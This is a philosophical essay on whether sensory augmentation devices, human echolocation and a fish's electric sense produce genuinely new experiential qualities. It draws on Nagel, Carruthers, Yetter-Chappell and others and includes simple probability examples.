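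We can ask whether a person has come to feel something that she had never felt before and couldn't have assembled from qualities she already knew. This question compares her experiences with one another, so it doesn't need a rule for assigning them to sight or touch. I think most of Wadle's objection therefore doesn't undermine it.

Whether a quality counts as new depends on how finely we divide qualities. Every unfamiliar shade of blue is new if we divide them finely enough, but nothing is new if we group all sensations together. Similarity judgements offer a less arbitrary way to divide them. An unfamiliar shade between two familiar blues fills a gap in the person's existing space of qualities, whereas a new basic quality should require an extra dimension.

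Suppose an achromatopsia patient's ratings put dark, middle and light grey on a line at 0, 5 and 10, and she judges a red patch to be about 7 away from both dark grey and light grey. Red must lie off the line, because the only point on it equally far from both ends is middle grey, which is 5 from each. If she also puts red 5 away from middle grey, a second dimension fits her ratings well, since the square root of 5² + 5² is about 7.

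The extra dimension might still be a familiar one, so the experimenter would also have to include grey patches that flickered or seemed to float above the screen. For a belt wearer, the experimenter would compare her sense of north with vibrations, imagined maps and simply knowing that north is to the left. If describing her sense of north still required a dimension that none of these shared, it would be much harder to explain as a familiar quality put to a new use.

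## What the experiments imply for processing unlike any human sense

Some African river fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field and sensing through their skin how nearby objects distort it. A stone conducts less current than the water around it, and a living plant conducts more, so the fish can tell them apart. Humans have no sense like this, and the devices in the experiments don't provide one. A belt wearer gets new information, but she processes it with human skin, nerves and brain.

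Most people who received signals about things humans can't normally sense reported buzzing, bubbling or some other quality they already knew. We can infer that a creature or system whose processing matches no human sense would also have familiar qualities only if whatever determined the quality for the human users also determines it for that creature or system. If the belt feels like a buzz because its motors excite nerves of touch, we learn nothing from it about a fish that senses electricity with organs humans don't have.

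The fish might experience a quality that no human has felt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes the best-known argument of this kind in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Bats find things by shrieking and listening for the echoes. Nagel thinks this sonar works unlike any human sense, and he sees "no reason to suppose that it is subjectively like anything we can experience". A further argument is that seeing and hearing feel nothing like each other, although similar brain cells process both. If such modest differences in processing go with such a large difference in experience, we should expect at least as large a difference between a human's experience and the fish's.

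The fish's experience might instead be familiar to us. The fish mostly needs to know where things are, how big they are and whether they are moving. People experience all of this through sight and touch, and trained device users report objects in space whether the signal arrives through the back or the ears. So the fish may experience a stone's position roughly as we do. This argument is weaker for the electrical difference between a stone and a plant of the same size, because no human sense detects it.

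The fish might also experience nothing. Human brains do a great deal without any accompanying experience. In one experiment, a rotating magnetic field apparently changed people's brain rhythms without their noticing. So the fish's response to electricity doesn't prove that it feels anything.

### How much a familiar report is worth

Everyone who tried these devices already had conscious senses, and almost every device sent its signal through one of them. The electrodes that bypassed the skin still sent current into a part of the brain that normally helps produce touch. So we should have expected people to report familiar sensations even if the fish has experiences that no human could imagine.

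Some invented numbers show how little such a report should change anyone's mind. Call it the novelty view that processing unlike any human sense produces qualities unlike any human quality. The rival view is that it produces only familiar ones. Suppose you start by thinking the two equally likely, and then ask a belt wearer what she feels. On the rival view, the probability that she reports a familiar quality is 0.9, since she might get carried away and claim a new one. On the novelty view it is 0.8, because most of her processing is still ordinary touch. She reports a buzz. The probability of the novelty view is now

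(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85,

or about 47 per cent. It has fallen by three percentage points.

Ten such reports would lower it to about 24 per cent if they were independent, but they aren't. The first wearer felt a buzz because a motor was shaking her skin, and the other nine wearers have their skin shaken in the same way, so reports after the first one or two add very little evidence.

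A report of a new quality would be stronger evidence. With the same numbers, such a report has a probability of 0.2 on the novelty view and 0.1 on the rival view, so one report would raise the probability of the novelty view from 50 to 67 per cent. It is therefore worth finding out whether the glow that the achromatopsia patients described was new to them, though even if it was, it might only be a crude version of a colour most people see.

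In a better experiment, a familiar report would be less likely if the novelty view were right. For example, a child might receive a compass signal directly in her brain from birth, so that some of her cortex developed around it. On the novelty view, one might put the probability of a familiar report at only 30 per cent. If she then said that north felt just like a tap on the arm, the probability of the novelty view would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Nobody should operate on a healthy baby for this purpose, so the evidence will probably continue to come from adults whose senses were already well established.

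### Two ways of feeling nothing

"No experience" can mean either that a conscious person processes one signal without being aware of it or that a system has no experience of any kind. The magnetic field experiment is at most an example of the first, because its participants had other experiences, such as feeling the chair underneath them.

Psychologists have studied other examples more thoroughly. In backward masking, they flash a picture and quickly follow it with a pattern, so that the viewer doesn't consciously see the picture although her brain processes it. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and the viewer sees one while the other temporarily disappears. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), Peter Carruthers treats these as standard cases of unconscious perception, along with the processing that guides a person's hand as she reaches for something.

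Carruthers thinks that a person becomes conscious of a signal when her brain broadcasts it to the systems she uses for planning, reflecting and reporting. If so, her brain has not broadcast the picture that disappears in binocular rivalry. We can learn something from this about how her brain handles competing signals, but not whether another creature has any experience. An animal that depended on magnetism, for example, might broadcast its magnetic signals all the time.

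Humans can perceive things unconsciously, so the fish's ability to avoid stones doesn't establish that it has experience, though this doesn't show that the fish lacks experience.

To conclude that a whole system feels nothing, we need a theory of what experience requires, or at least a reason to choose a starting assumption. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober propose that we should assume aliens are conscious if they behave in sophisticated ways, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious when equally sophisticated creatures are not. They drop this assumption for things designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness, which they take to include a broad class of robots. Their argument is about whether aliens have experiences, and it leaves open whether an alien's electric sense would feel like touch.

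### What the fish would experience on four views

The last section compared several factors that might determine the quality human users report. Four of them also apply to the fish: its skill, its neural tissue, the structure of its discriminations and the information it represents.

If the quality depends on sensorimotor skill, as O'Regan and Noë think, it depends on the fish's grasp of how its movements change the electric signal. The distortion from a stone fades quickly with distance. The fish can sense objects on both sides of its body at once, and bending its tail changes the whole field. No human sense follows these rules, so the fish should have an experience unlike ours, and an alien that had mastered the same rules should share it. A diver with an electric sensor might share only a little of it because she has no tail to bend. O'Regan and Noë also hold that a creature is aware of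 what it senses only if it uses that information in thought or planning, and it's hard to say how much planning a fish does.

Neural tissue may be necessary for having any experience at all. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) links felt experience to nervous systems with certain network interactions and large-scale patterns of activity. Researchers could look for these features in a fish, but finding them wouldn't show what electricity feels like to the fish. Alternatively, the particular tissue may determine the quality of the experience, as when current in the touch cortex feels like touch. In that case, the human experiments are of almost no use here, because the fish processes its electric sense in brain structures that humans don't use for anything similar.

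If experience requires neural tissue, an alien without neurons would have none. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, object that recent arguments for a biological requirement mostly concern *humanlike* consciousness. An alien could lack everything that makes human experience possible and still have a very different kind of experience. Evidence about what humans need therefore can't simply be extended to other beings, though the objection doesn't prove that experience is possible without neurons.

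Structure is easier to measure. Researchers could record which objects the fish treats as similar and map the results, as they do for human colours. If the map matched no human one, the quality would be new. If it had exactly the same shape as the map of human colours, a strict version of this view would imply that a stone gives the fish the same quality that some colour gives us, although the sense has nothing to do with light. Most people will find that hard to believe. A weaker version, on which structure determines only part of what an experience is like, is more plausible. Nagel suggests that people could describe the structural features of perception objectively, even to someone born blind, but thinks the description would leave something out.

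If the quality depends on the information represented, the fish's experience should be partly familiar and partly new. It represents the stone's distance, as human sight does, and also how well the stone conducts electricity, which no human sense represents. Experiments with the devices have hardly tested this, because the devices turn unfamiliar properties into familiar ones. The belt presents north as a direction, and people with implanted magnets describe a field as a shape. A better test would be Macpherson's imaginary device that conveys tastes through a code of finger presses. If she's right that nobody would start tasting salt through it, either information alone doesn't determine the quality, or the person only *knows* that salt is there and doesn't represent it as a sense does.

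### Does the fish's experience have to be like something in particular?

Nagel thinks a bat's experience has a specific character that humans can't conceive. He imagines intelligent Martians who are equally unable to conceive of human experience. If they concluded that there was nothing precise it was like to be human, we would know they were wrong, because we know what it is like. So our failure to imagine the bat's experience is no evidence that it lacks a definite character. That seems right to me, but the argument relies on our already knowing that humans are conscious, and we don't have that kind of knowledge about the fish.

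Carruthers thinks there may be nothing to know. His argument has four steps:

1. Each of us understands what "experience" means from our own case.
2. In humans, it picks out information that the brain broadcasts widely, and this broadcast either happens or doesn't.
3. Other animals have systems that resemble the human ones in some respects and not others.
4. Experience itself doesn't come in degrees. A faint voice is still definitely like something to hear.

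Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether other animals have experiences, because nothing in our own case settles how much resemblance to us is enough. We could choose a cut-off, but no fact would make it the correct one. In the comments below his post, he says the same about human infants and some adults with brain damage.

Another commenter, Eric Thomson, replies that cats might be conscious even if we could never find out what their experience was like, and that a complete theory should at least tell us whether they have any. Carruthers answers that this is a fault in his theory only for someone who already believes that experience is something more than the broadcast. The argument also depends heavily on its last step. If a creature could be *partly* conscious, partial resemblance to humans might give it partial experience, and we wouldn't have to conclude that there was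 no fact about whether it was conscious.

Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, defends a milder position. He argues that if experience is just a complex physical or functional property, there are probably many similar properties, and the human one isn't uniquely important. An alien could then be unconscious and yet have a state that mattered just as much in its mental life. There might still be an answer to whether the alien is conscious, but someone who already knew how it worked would learn nothing important from that answer. Derek Parfit found this sort of view incredible because he thought that whether a wriggling creature is in great pain can't be a mere matter of words. Lee accepts that many people share Parfit's reaction, but thinks that those who believe experience is purely physical may have to give that reaction up.

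None of the four views about the fish guarantees a definite answer, because the features they rely on, such as skill and structure, can resemble their human counterparts to varying degrees. If Nagel is right that there is always a further fact about what an experience is like, then the fish's experience is definite if it has one. If Carruthers is right, there is no such further fact. An intermediate possibility is that the fish definitely has an experience but it is indefinite whether we should call it a kind of touch, just as people can see a blue-green shade clearly and disagree about whether it is blue.

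An experience can also leave out details without being indefinite. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell (2025) looks straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle at the edge of her vision. It looks coloured, but no particular colour. The edge of the retina has far fewer cones than the centre, and the brain pools the information from them, so she concludes that the experience omits the exact shade and calls such experiences "sparse". A barn owl, which can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, might not understand how a human could hear a baby crying only "somewhere to the right".

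Yetter-Chappell argues that if human experience can omit a little, another creature's could omit much more. The fish might experience a stone as nearby and on its left without experiencing any exact outline. But her case for the water bottle depends on a match between how things seem to her and how the eye works, and we know only the fish's anatomy, not how things seem to it.

### What people learn by echolocating

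Humans can get a little closer to the bat's sense than to the fish's. Schwitzgebel and Gordon's *Human Echolocation* describes a 1944 experiment by Supa and colleagues in which blind people and blindfolded sighted people walked towards a large board and stopped just before they reached it. After about thirty attempts, the sighted people were nearly as accurate as the blind ones. Supa and colleagues then had everyone walk in socks, gave them earplugs, and finally played noise into their ears. With the noise playing, they hit the board every time. In later experiments, blindfolded people could sometimes tell a circle from a square or a triangle by its echoes.

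These results suggest that Nagel overstated the difference between bat sonar and the human senses, and an article in Prospect also denies that sonar is beyond our comprehension. Nagel allows in a footnote that someone who knew what it was like to be a blind person using echoes might be able to imagine, roughly, what a bat's much finer sonar is like. He objects instead that a man who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

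Someone who learns to echolocate acquires a new ability and so isn't just imagining, but the ability doesn't settle what the experience is like. For a long time, many blind people believed they avoided obstacles through "facial vision", a feeling of pressure on the face. One of Supa's blind participants was sure he used sensations in his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of tests and several collisions. Other researchers later found that many people still report the pressure even when they know they are using sound.

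Schwitzgebel and Gordon argued in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* (2000) that echoes were unlikely to feel like pressure. They are less certain in the later chapter, partly because Gordon now thinks he sometimes feels pressure himself. They still believe that the experience is usually auditory, and that people who deny hearing silent objects are mistaken about their own experience.

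People with much the same skill either have different experiences or describe similar experiences differently. Either way, a person who learns to find a wall by its echoes can't be sure what the wall is like even for another human echolocator. She has much less reason to think she knows what it is like for a bat, whose calls are too high for her to hear and whose brain analyses them in far more detail.

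The mistake about facial vision also makes the reports of device users less informative. If practised echolocators can be wrong about which sense they are using, a belt wearer may say "vibration" because she knows that the belt vibrates. In the probability example, this would raise the chance that she reports a familiar sensation if the novelty view is true. If that chance rose from 0.8 to 0.9, her report would no longer favour either view.

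### Using devices and robots to describe experience

A few authors connect sensory augmentation with artificial systems. Ron Chrisley spoke at a 2009 workshop on sensory augmentation, and his statement, *Sensory Augmentation, Synthetic Phenomenology and Interactive Empiricism*, proposes that philosophers use the devices themselves. He thinks using them could change a philosopher's concept of experience, and that arguments alone can't produce the conceptual changes a science of consciousness needs. He is less interested in testing a hypothesis about what the devices feel like.

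Chrisley suggests using reaction times and classification errors to measure whether training has changed how someone thinks about perception, since people may not notice such a change or be able to report it. But these measures couldn't show that the person now thinks about perception more accurately, and two philosophers might spend a month with the same device and come away with opposite convictions.

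His term "synthetic phenomenology" covers two projects. The first describes the experiences that an artefact, such as a robot, has or models. The second uses an artefact to help describe an experience, whoever has it. The artefact needn't feel anything for this second project, since, as Chrisley and Parthemore point out in *Synthetic Phenomenology*, researchers can use artefacts without experiences to model organisms that have them. They want to generate pictures of what a visual experience contains by using a robot that perceives and acts, because words often describe this content badly. A flight simulator can similarly show what a pilot would see without seeing anything itself.

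The same method might help a belt wearer describe her sense of space. A model could track how the buzz moves as she turns and which buildings she expects to find to the north, and she could say where its pictures differed from her experience. The resulting description might be much better than "wider and deeper", but it would describe her experience, and we would still need a separate reason to think that the model had any experience itself.

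Whether an artefact could have sensory qualities depends partly on whether experience requires biological tissue. Carmelo Calì observes that synthetic phenomenology is likely to sound odd to anybody who assumes that things can appear only to a biological creature. Yetter-Chappell, by contrast, thinks that conscious AI is plausible in the future, and that its experiences might be far sparser than ours. A computer vision system can store an object as red and round without storing its texture, and engineers can change which features it stores. But she distinguishes leaving out features in this way from having sparse experience. The sentence "A man walks into a bar" also leaves out the man's height, but a sentence doesn't experience anything.
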